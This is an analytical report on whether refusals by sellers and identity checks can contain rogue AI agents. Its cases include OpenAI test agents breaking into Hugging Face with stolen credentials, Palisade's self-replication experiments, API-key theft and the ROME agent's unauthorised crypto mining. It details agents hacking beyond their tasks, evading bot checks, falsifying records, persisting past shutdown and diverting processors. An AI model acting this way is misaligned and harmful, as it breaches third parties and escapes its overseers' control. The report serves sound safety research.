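The agents used one another for labour. One agent with an unusually large allowance of computing time sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It also appointed recruiters to find agents that were nearly out of time and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Some agents needed a lot of pressure. A few bartered, such as one that offered to watch another's work if the other would do the same for it. These are the only trades the investigators describe, and none involved money.

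The agents hardly tried to get help from people. One noticed that it could send email from the machine at Modal and considered asking the owner of a restricted dataset for access. It put the idea to the board, but another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating someone into letting you in), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected was working from the same hacked machine and probably joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or ethically doubtful, but nearly all of them carried on.

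On 19 July, after the Hugging Face attack was over, agents that had got into OpenAI's own cloud account set up load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and which cloud companies normally charge for. The cloud company supplied them because the order came from OpenAI's account. This amounted to a purchase, but the agents again made it through an existing customer's account.

### Trying the front door

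The agents did not buy anything in their own name in any of these steps. They came closest on 10 July, when some of them tried to deal with Hugging Face more or less as ordinary users would.

The agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI's technical report lists no new accounts, and OpenAI told the outside investigators that it had not observed any agent succeed. The agents also requested access to restricted datasets, whose owners decide who may read them. According to Wijk and colleagues, a few agents got approval for some datasets. Others got no reply or wanted datasets that were not open to requests. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their traffic came from an OpenAI server, and a number of agents started looking for ways to avoid being rejected.

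An earlier attempt took place on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated OpenAI test asked for access to two restricted datasets on Hugging Face. They were using other people's credentials there during the same two hours.

A basic Hugging Face account is free, so even a successful sign-up would not have been a purchase. Hugging Face was like the free services in the leaflet example. On the evidence so far, it kept bots out fairly well, since no agent seems to have got an account of its own.

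The approvals are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that refusal will contain agents. Users have to log in to request a restricted dataset, so if no agent managed to open an account, the successful requests must have come from other people's accounts. The investigators found that one agent chose among stolen accounts for this purpose and picked one because it looked established. A dataset owner who received such a request would have seen a real user's account and history.

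Being refused new accounts also delayed the agents very little. They had found the exposed credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, before most of their attempts to sign up, and they got their first confidential data out of Hugging Face about 19 hours later. If Hugging Face had required a payment card and a passport from every new user, the agents would have had even less chance of opening an account, but they used accounts that already existed. Finding and cancelling the exposed credentials sooner would have hindered them much more.

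### How much the investigators could check

The claim that the agents bought nothing rests mostly on the fact that neither account of the intrusion mentions a purchase. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches across about 1,300 agents' records for things such as attempts to deceive people or alter messages, but none of the searches was for payments. A small purchase with a stolen card might have gone unnoticed, although OpenAI was tracing outside accounts for its own reasons and would have had a fair chance of finding it.

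The investigators acknowledge other weaknesses. They estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though all those the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise it. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

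OpenAI set limits as well. It could remove anything non-public from the investigators' text, although they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without their noting it. It also set the period they examined, which ended on 13 July, and excluded its own response from their remit. The investigators took no fee, but they say that not wanting to discourage other companies from letting investigators in affected some of their drafting decisions.

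None of this casts much doubt on the broad inventory. OpenAI itself described the most important items, the machine at Modal and the account at Organization 1, and Modal confirmed its part. Hugging Face had also found the Organization 1 account in its separate investigation. The agents' motives are less certain, because the evidence for them depends much more on an AI model's interpretation of other AI models' reasoning.

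### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, since agents would likely have mentioned it beforehand if they were all about to run out of time. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it can hardly have been trying to stop it.

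Activity fell sharply after the coordinators were lost, but the stolen credentials were still useful to the remaining agents, which did some of the most serious work. That evening they got into Hugging Face's private company network, and shortly after midnight they used that access to download the private code.

Hugging Face stopped that on the 13th by revoking the credentials and closing off its systems. It also contacted Modal to shut the agents out of the rented machine. Some agents attributed the sudden loss of access to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait.

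Revoking a credential is a security measure that works against anyone who holds the credential, including its rightful owner. It would work just as well at a university or government office that had never sold anything. Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was at that point and did not need to find out, whereas a bank has to find something wrong with an applicant to refuse an account.

Modal's part is closer to commercial gatekeeping, because cloud companies cut off customers after complaints. But the customer here was another victim, and the complaint came from a company that had already detected the attack. Modal could help end the attack once someone reported it, but its checks on new customers could not have prevented it.

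The clearest refusal by a commercial service in this incident affected Hugging Face itself. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack by sending the records to AI models rented from other companies, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face pointed out that the attacker had faced no such restriction, and advised other companies to have their own model ready before they need one.

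That refusal came from a different kind of gatekeeper than a bank or card network, because a company that rents out an AI model can read what the customer asks for and what the model does. OpenAI says that the filters it uses for paying customers would have flagged the test as high-risk. In a new experiment by the company, its normal setup for customers cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1 per cent of the earlier level. The result is preliminary and OpenAI has the most to gain from it, though Wijk and colleagues also think it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. A criminal who rented these models from OpenAI would have had to get past those filters, but the agents in the test didn't have to because they weren't customers.

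### Dependence on OpenAI's hardware

Someone who trusts gatekeepers could fairly object that the agents were never independent, because they all ran on processors that OpenAI controlled. They had root access (full control) on at least one Hugging Face server and on the rented machine at Modal, but neither account describes an agent trying to move its own model there. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 9 July, there would have been no attack. An agent without a company to run it would have to find processors elsewhere, and for a group this large the own-name price would be high enough to attract a seller's attention.

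The sudden stop on 12 July supports the objection, because the leading agents disappeared and could do nothing about it. The incident is therefore poor evidence that agents could keep themselves running. To do that, they would need something more, such as stolen API keys or hacked machines powerful enough to run a model.

What the agents had built was harder to switch off. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier ones had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access to part of those systems. The outside investigators also found that a later set of agents had rediscovered the message board and adopted some of its methods. The agent that founded the board, knowing it would soon stop, had passed a file of its findings to a new agent with the same task and far more time.

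OpenAI owned the agents and was not a gatekeeper, as the objection assumes. A seller has to decide whether to deal with a stranger, but OpenAI had already decided to run these agents, wanted them to work hard for days, and had turned off its own filters to see how far they would get. It could have stopped them at any time, but it did not know until 20 July that they had attacked anyone. It halted all work with the main model on 25 July. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models in such tests and says this monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. The staff would still have had to decide to stop the test, which they did not do on 27 June.

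## Copying an AI onto hacked machines: the Palisade experiment of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's processors. To outlast the company that runs it, an agent would have to run a model on a machine the company doesn't control. Researchers call this self-replication. In early discussions of the danger, the agent usually opened a cloud account and paid for a server. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a security research group, tested a version in which the agent breaks into the server instead.

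### What earlier tests found about identity checks

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which the British government body published in April 2025, divided replication into four abilities:

- obtaining the model's weights from the company that guards them;
- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power;
- installing the model on new machines;
- persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control.

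The institute tested each ability separately, mostly against simulated banks and cloud companies. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had that chance in nine groups.

One task required a model to pass a simple identity check with a fake identity card and a matching selfie. The institute reported that models "fail completely", and concluded that they would struggle to use the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". This is more of an obstacle to using banks than to getting computing power. The same models were good at navigating cloud sellers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. The task of opening an Amazon cloud account involved email and text-message verification, and the institute's description mentions no identity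 card.

The failure may not have lasted long either. Some models tried to draw the card with a few lines of code, and the institute expected much better results once models could use newer image generators.

Scores had risen by December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. Models were best at getting money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves and staying installed. The institute had seen no model try to replicate unprompted, and thought models would probably fail under real conditions.

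### How the Palisade experiment worked

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could both break into a second machine and install a copy of itself there. Earlier experiments had given the model access to the second machine from the start.

In most runs, two sealed-off compartments on one server stood in for two computers. The first held the agent, and the second ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one security flaw. They told the agent to break in, find login details and set up a working copy of a model on the second computer, together with its harness, the software that lets a model use tools. The agent had to find the flaw itself, and no human helped after the first instruction.

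A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The copy did not have to attack anything.

The team tested four open-weight models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and each of these copied its own weights. Claude and GPT models could not do that, because their weights stay on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. They installed the largest of the Qwen models instead. The results for the first target were:

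| Model | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
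| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it overstates how often the models that refused most succeeded. Across all runs, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15 per cent and Qwen3.5-122B in 7 per cent. Refusals are a weak protection in an open-weight model, since anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

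The samples are small. With 36 attempts, the true rate is plausibly between about 65 and 90 per cent for Opus 4.6 and between about 2 and 18 per cent for Opus 4. These ranges are far apart, so chance cannot explain the improvement.

The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 had little to do with hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the model's weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control about as reliably (35 of 36) and usually finished the installation. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade links the improvement to progress in both hacking and coding. The step-by-step results fit progress in coding, or perhaps system administration, much better. The targets were too easy to show whether Opus 4.6 was better at hacking.

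Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.5-122B from machines that an earlier run had set up and gave it new targets with different flaws. Its success rate was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy launching the next attack. The researchers then stopped it.

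An AI with a 6 per cent success rate can still spread, because a copy can try again. It would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. Successful copying took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take about as long, 17 attempts would fit into less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to notice an intruder. Finding 17 suitable machines to attack would be a bigger problem for the agent than the time needed.

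### What the experiment made easy

Air and colleagues list many ways their test was easier than the real world. Each target had a single, simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. The application also stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The researchers gave the agent the target's address, and every target had suitable processors and enough disk space. An agent on the open internet would have to find such machines first, and the team thinks this is probably the main obstacle.

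The agents were also told to replicate, so the experiment measured only whether they could. It provides no evidence about whether a model would try to without instructions.

A further weakness of the 81 per cent success rate is that it would not carry over to the next generation. Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself, and that model managed 19 per cent on the same test. Palisade's public simulator appears to ignore this. According to The Decoder, it assumes an unlimited supply of targets, chains the copies together at the measured rates and arrives at 13,000 copies from Opus within twelve hours. Palisade presents that number as an upper limit, and getting near it would require someone to steal Opus's weights first.

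Two outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were unimpressed. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, called the break-in a series of fairly standard steps. He thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself, because it needs too much hardware. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the system as "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The experts' practical objection was that moving the largest Qwen model's files, about 119 gigabytes, across a monitored office network should look suspicious. Watkins worried more about criminals who use agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

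Palisade argues that these barriers will not last, because hacking is among the fastest-improving abilities of AI models and open-weight models would soon catch up with the best closed ones. Air and colleagues respond to the concern about suspicious traffic by arguing that companies that work with AI move files of this size all the time. This is convincing for the machines that matter here, since a server able to run a large model probably belongs to someone who downloads large models, but it is less convincing for an ordinary office.

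The forecast about open-weight models came true within months. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Z.ai's new open-weight model could build complete attacks on software by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the first model able to do so. Anthropic published the analysis and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open-weight models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.3 that month and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

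Watkins's worry about criminals is broadly compatible with Palisade's results. A criminal could release such a worm deliberately, which is the first of Air and colleagues' two scenarios. It is also the easier one, because a person can choose the model, find the first targets and pay for the first server.

### Which hacked machines could run a model

Most computers on the internet would be useless to an agent trying to copy a large model, because they have too little memory. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often train models at 16 bits and then round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits to save space, which somewhat reduces the models' quality.

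| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The data-centre processors in Palisade's experiment had 80 GB of memory each. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 54 GB, so it fits on one. Qwen3.5-122B fits on two because its files total 119 GB, just under 8 bits per parameter. At 16 bits it would need more than two. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits, which takes at least seven processors and in practice a server with eight. All of these models also need some memory for the text they are working on.

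An ordinary web server or office laptop has no such processor. A hacker can still use it to hide traffic or store files, but it can't run a capable model. A good gaming computer, with perhaps 32 GB on its graphics card, could run the 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits with little memory to spare. To run a model with around a trillion parameters, the agent would have to break into a server built for AI work. Air and colleagues note that few machines reachable from the internet have suitable processors.

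The owners of those servers also have reason to notice. The processors are expensive, people queue to use them, and a stolen model that fills 54 GB of an 80 GB processor may cause the owner's next job to fail. An agent could look for idle machines, but it would be choosing from an already small group.

If the hacked server was bought outright, by a university for example, no seller can interfere with the agent. Many AI servers are rented, though, and the cloud company could cut off an agent running on a customer's server after a complaint, as Modal did. Heavy use of the processor would not alert the company sooner, because that is what its customers pay for.

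Stealing computing power to run a small model would not save much money. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the single processor that ran Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy would cost less than $50 a day. An agent might still steal computing power to avoid an identity check or to get hundreds of processors.

### Television boxes as hosts

Five months after Palisade's paper, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) considered smaller models and machines in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They looked at cheap household devices with an internet connection, which are often badly secured. They suggest that small models may be only months from being able to spread across them, although the number of copies might take days to double.

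The hardware test shows how little computing power these devices offer. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers bought fifteen off-brand television boxes with 4 GB of memory for $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-word answer would take nearly half an hour.

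华尔街见闻 also reports an estimate that two million such boxes, the size of one real botnet, could run about 133,000 copies of the model and do as much work as 40 H100s, a common data-centre processor. The article gives a total of 80,000 tokens a second, but at the measured 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total is about 52,000, which is nearer to the output of 26 H100s. On either figure, an agent that took over all two million boxes would have the equivalent of three to five rented servers, though nobody could turn all the boxes off at once.

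The researchers themselves divided the model among the boxes. In a different test, they asked GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to analyse its break-in, to spread a model across eight machines on a closed network. It took over all eight in four of five runs, and seven in the other. But the model it spread had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2 itself, so this result has the same weakness as the one for Opus 4.6. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters report, adds that the researchers had removed some of the security steps.

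Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. A copy able to make further copies would then fit on a gaming computer, so many more hacked machines could run one.

Both the Palisade and the Anthropic experiments ran on machines that the researchers had set up or rented. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), an Engadget feature of 31 October, still treated replication as something to come. Live Science mentions an incident from December 2025 that came closer to real theft, in which researchers linked to Alibaba said an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The account contains no mention of the agent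 copying itself.

### The dispute over processor supply

If hacked machines are too few or too weak, a rogue agent can grow only by getting processors some other way, such as from sellers. Well before Palisade's experiment, people who work on AI safety argued on an online forum about whether the world could shut such agents out.

The sceptics thought rogue agents would stay marginal because they would have to hide from everyone who wanted to shut them down while trying to keep pace with leading AI companies that have far more processors. Once the agents were spending millions of dollars, they would amount to a large criminal organisation, which the police have many ways to find. One sceptic thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. The same sceptic compared them to North Korea's weapons programme,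 a real problem but a much smaller one than a race between great powers.

Their opponents thought payments would be hard to stop as well. Processors are spread around the world in gaming computers and small data centres, nobody keeps track of them all, and many sellers ask few questions. An agent could recruit people to buy for it or to set up a front company. If America and its allies tightened their rules, another country might keep its rules loose to attract business. One participant reported that a week earlier he or she had rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. By the arithmetic above, each server could hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits.

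Larger models would need several servers working together. Another participant estimated that a model of 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits could run across twenty eight-processor servers with ordinary data-centre connections, using perhaps a fifth to a quarter of their full speed. That would be wasteful, and a customer renting 160 processors is much easier to notice than one renting eight.

The most detailed case against the sceptics argued only that rogue agents of roughly human ability, split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, might be very hard to eliminate completely. Its author did not expect them to get even 5 per cent of the world's processors. The author thought the world could probably keep them out of most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers handled newer processors with more care.

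The two sides held similar views on how big rogue agents could grow, but disagreed more about whether a surviving remnant would matter. The sceptics thought a world able to pause AI development could easily suppress it. One opponent guessed that powerful rogue agents might make a serious attempt at such a slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work, because the agents could pull ahead while everyone else held back. On either view, refusing to sell to an agent limits its scale, but neither side showed that this refusal could prevent a small agent from surviving.

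METR (2024) was more worried about scale. It had expected rogue agents without legal standing to struggle to earn money and obtain processors, but it found nothing decisive to stop them multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It calculated that 5 per cent of the market in business email scams, in which criminals typically pose as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That share is a lot to assume in a trade full of experienced criminals. The agents would also have to spend most of the money with someone willing to sell or rent out processors in bulk, which is where the sceptics' argument is strongest.

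Palisade's results show that hacking can give an AI processors that no seller controls, but the memory a model needs keeps this source small for now. The television boxes show that the number of machines is a misleading measure of computing power, which weakens a forum commenter's suggestion that an agent good at hacking might take over more than 90 per cent of the internet and have more computing power than the AI companies.

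An agent could also avoid the memory problem by copying itself without the weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps its character and instructions in a few text files and uses a model running elsewhere. Copying the text files is trivial, and almost any hacked computer could hold them. But each copy has to send its requests to a company that runs the model, and the company can cut off the account the copy uses, which may well belong to somebody else.

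## Computing power billed to someone else: the theft of METR's API key

In March 2026 outside attackers stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks. METR (2026) published an account of the theft in August. The attackers were not AI agents, but an agent with a stolen key could do the same. It would not need to find a machine big enough to hold a model, because the company selling the access would run the model.

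### Three weeks on METR's key

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented server, which the researcher had deliberately put online behind a login page. The software, written by an AI, had a flaw that silently switched off the login, so for several days anyone on the internet could reach the agents. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for signs of AI tools. After finding this site, the attacker asked an agent for its API key and got it.

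The key worked only for publicly available models, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information. The attacker did get computing power. At $2 an hour for a data-centre processor, the top of the range that Air and colleagues gave, $600,000 would rent nearly 600 processors for three weeks. The stolen requests probably used fewer, since the price of model access also covers the seller's other costs and profit.

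METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff run very large tests, so they were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages, many of which meant nothing. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the seller had rejected for exceeding the rate limit. The model's developer had given METR free credits, so no invoice came and no budget ran out. METR could not have put a spending limit on this kind of key at the time.

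Eventually the staff realised the extra use did not come from any test. They traced it to the researcher's server, shut the server down, replaced the credentials on it and told the AI company. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it again, apparently for money and possibly to get access to leading models. The hackers relied heavily on agents to search for weaknesses, but METR found no sign that they obtained any private data.

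### Why the seller's checks did not help

The company that supplied the model had already approved METR as a customer and valued it enough to give it free credits. The attacker's requests carried METR's key, so they appeared to come from METR. A stricter identity check would have made no difference, because METR would have passed it. No bank could have blocked the requests either, because no money changed hands. This is the clearest example of a borrowed customer, since the attacker posed as a customer the company had good reason to want.

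The seller could still have ended the theft at any time by cancelling the key, but only after noticing that something was wrong. METR mentions no warning from the seller. A sudden rise in use would have been weak evidence of theft, because METR's work involves running very large tests.

Ordinary customers get a similar response. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports being billed $6,909 for about a month of Gemini requests that the user never made. The user quotes Google's support staff as saying that use of an account generally counts as "valid usage" unless Google caused it by mistake.

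Sellers may look harder for fraud when they bear the loss. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised purchases to $50, so card issuers lose money when they miss a fraud, whereas an AI company can often bill the victim. But this cannot fully explain how hard sellers look, because the developer was giving METR computing power for free, and so bore the loss itself, yet the theft still lasted three weeks.

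### The resale market and the large bills

Sysdig, a security company, dates this kind of theft to May 2024 and describes a growing market in stolen access. In August 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described resellers in this market known as transfer stations. They pass customers' requests to AI companies using other people's keys and charge a fraction of the official price. Many customers are just developers who want cheap access.

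Unit 42 says it has dealt with cases in which a reseller was using a stolen key within minutes, leading to "nearly a million dollars in charges" before anyone stopped it. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* treats this as the loss from a single case, but Unit 42's wording could mean the total for several. Unit 42 names no victims, and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such thefts.

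These resellers offer agents a way to buy access without passing an identity check. Okta, which sells login systems, found in *Free tokens for sale* that they accept cryptocurrency and that many ask for no personal information. An agent with some cryptocurrency could therefore buy from them in its own name. Like the launderers who handle North Korea's money, they have little reason to refuse. However, Okta warns that AI companies may cut off the accounts a reseller uses without notice, and that the reseller can read every request and may secretly substitute a weaker model.

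The best-known bill is smaller. On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used a key belonging to three software developers in Mexico to run up $82,314 in Gemini charges. Their usual bill was $180 a month. The story comes from one developer's Reddit post, which Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* and other outlets repeated. Google's representative told the developers, who feared bankruptcy, that customers are responsible for protecting their own keys. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, notes conflicting claims about whether the developers had published the key themselves.

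METR might have published the key without doing anything foolish. For years Google told developers that keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret and could go in a website's public code. Leon showed in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that if a developer later switched on Gemini in the same project, the old key could give access to it too, without any warning. His company, Truffle Security, searched a November 2025 archive of web pages and found 2,863 working keys of this kind, including some of Google's own.

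Google at first called this intended behaviour, then accepted that it was a bug. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini has rejected unrestricted keys since 19 June 2026. Another forum post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), reports that a family tyre shop in Brazil was billed $14,000 nine days before that change.

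### How many keys and open servers there are

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) give the most careful count of working keys that anyone could find on public websites. They searched the front pages of about ten million popular sites for keys to 14 services and checked with each service whether the keys worked. Of 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, 181 worked. Another 385 working keys belonged to cloud accounts at Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, and some of these could presumably be used to rent processors.

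These numbers are a minimum, because the researchers checked only front pages and did not test Google's keys. Across the 14 services, a key stayed exposed for 12 months on average. After the researchers wrote to the owners, 71 per cent of the OpenAI exposures disappeared from the websites within two weeks. But many owners deleted the key from the page without cancelling it, so anyone who had already copied it could keep using it.

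GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives a much larger figure of 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81 per cent in a year. GitGuardian searches code that programmers publish on GitHub, and sells tools for finding leaks. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that the company's total for 2024 does not show how many of the detected secrets still worked or were misused. Fewer than one in five apparent OpenAI keys in Demir and colleagues' sample worked.

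Thieves also take keys from infected computers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data that criminals had given away as a free sample in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers and contained 24 working keys for AI services, about one for every 245 computers. None of these counts measures how much someone can spend with a typical key before hitting a limit, which an agent would need to know.

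Some model servers require no key. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that run open-weight models with a program called Ollama and accept requests from the internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. The owner pays for the electricity used by strangers' requests but receives no separate bill for them.

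The total overstates what a stranger could use. The scans lasted 293 days, and more than a third of the machines appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared persistently, and a group of 5,000 capable machines was online 87 per cent of the time. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and most were compressed to 4 bits. Models of that size and compression need at most 7 GB of memory, by the same calculation as for Palisade's experiment, so many of these machines are probably ordinary computers. Their models could write spam for an agent, but they would be a poor substitute for the ones METR's thief was using.

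### When a bill works as an alarm

A customer who pays for model access will usually discover a theft sooner or later because the charges are wrong. How soon depends on the customer's normal use and on the speed of the theft:

| Victim | Normal use | Stolen use | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Heavy, with free credits | About $600,000 | Three weeks |
| Developers in Mexico | $180 a month | $82,314 | Two days |
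| Owner of an unused prototype | Almost none | About $6,000 | 40 minutes |
| Gemini user billed $6,909 | Not stated | $6,909 | About a month |

The prototype's owner had the best protection. According to *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, the project had been idle for months when the charges began on 28 April 2026, and Google's automated systems suspended it shortly after the spike. In this case the seller limited the damage without knowing who the thief was. The last victim lost about $230 a day, a small fraction of the Mexican developers' daily loss, but the theft went on far longer.

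Bills can also come too late. The tyre shop's owner wrote that the charges took ten hours to appear. Unit 42 points out that an attacker who takes over a developer's whole account, instead of a single key, can also remove its spending limits and turn off the alerts.

A hard limit is better than an alarm because nobody has to be watching. In April 2026 Google began capping how much a Gemini account can spend in a month. The cap is $250 for new paying customers, $2,000 for the next tier, and $20,000 to $100,000 or more for customers who have paid at least $1,000 in total. A company spending $180 a month would reach that top tier in about six months, and a thief could then run up enough charges to ruin it.

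Customers can set a lower limit for each project. But Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says the limit takes about ten minutes to stop spending, and that the customer pays for anything over it. At the rate of the prototype theft, those ten minutes would cost the customer $1,500.

Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, a complaint on Google's forum, objected to limits and asked why the company couldn't just charge customers and let them pay. For the first few hours, a business whose product suddenly becomes popular would look much like a theft victim, and it would not want the seller to cut it off.

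All these alarms work best against thieves who use a key heavily. A reseller has reason to use a key as fast as possible, before the owner cancels it or another thief finds it. An agent trying only to keep running could take much less. A customer who spends thousands of dollars a day might not notice another $20, and spending limits would not stop it. This is a guess about what the alarms would miss, because there is no known case of an agent running this way for long. Staying unnoticed would also limit what the agent could do, because a large project would need a lot of access and the charges would be noticeable.

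### ROME and the diverted processors

An agent can also misuse the hardware used to train it. The Alibaba-linked researchers who reported unauthorised mining in December 2025 were building an agent called ROME. A short passage in their technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes what happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

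Alibaba Cloud's firewall issued alerts that the training servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. Mining uses processors to do calculations that earn new coins. The team first suspected an outside hacker or a faulty setting. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, and the team found from the training records that they coincided with times when the agent was running code.

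The agent had diverted processors from its own training to mining. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which could let someone outside control the server. Neither action was in its instructions or required for its tasks.

The paper does not report how long the mining lasted, how much it earned or who would have received the coins. It calls the behaviour a side effect of training and includes none of the agent's reasoning, so it provides little evidence that the agent wanted money. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported in March 2026 that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately commented.

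As with OpenAI's agents in July, the computing power came from the developer. Mining turns processors into cryptocurrency without a customer, employer or bank, although an exchange could still refuse the coins. The team learned of the mining from a firewall, and the extra cost did not expose this agent either. Mining also uses processors that the agent needs itself, so an agent would give up some computing power to get money that it might then spend on computing power.

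### What botnets can supply

Botnets, the networks of hijacked devices that spammers used, already exist, and an agent could take one over or pay criminals to use it. In July 2025 Google sued the unknown operators of a botnet called BadBox 2.0, which had infected more than ten million devices, many of them cheap television boxes. Some already had the malware when their owners bought them. The operators used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to the owners' home internet connections.

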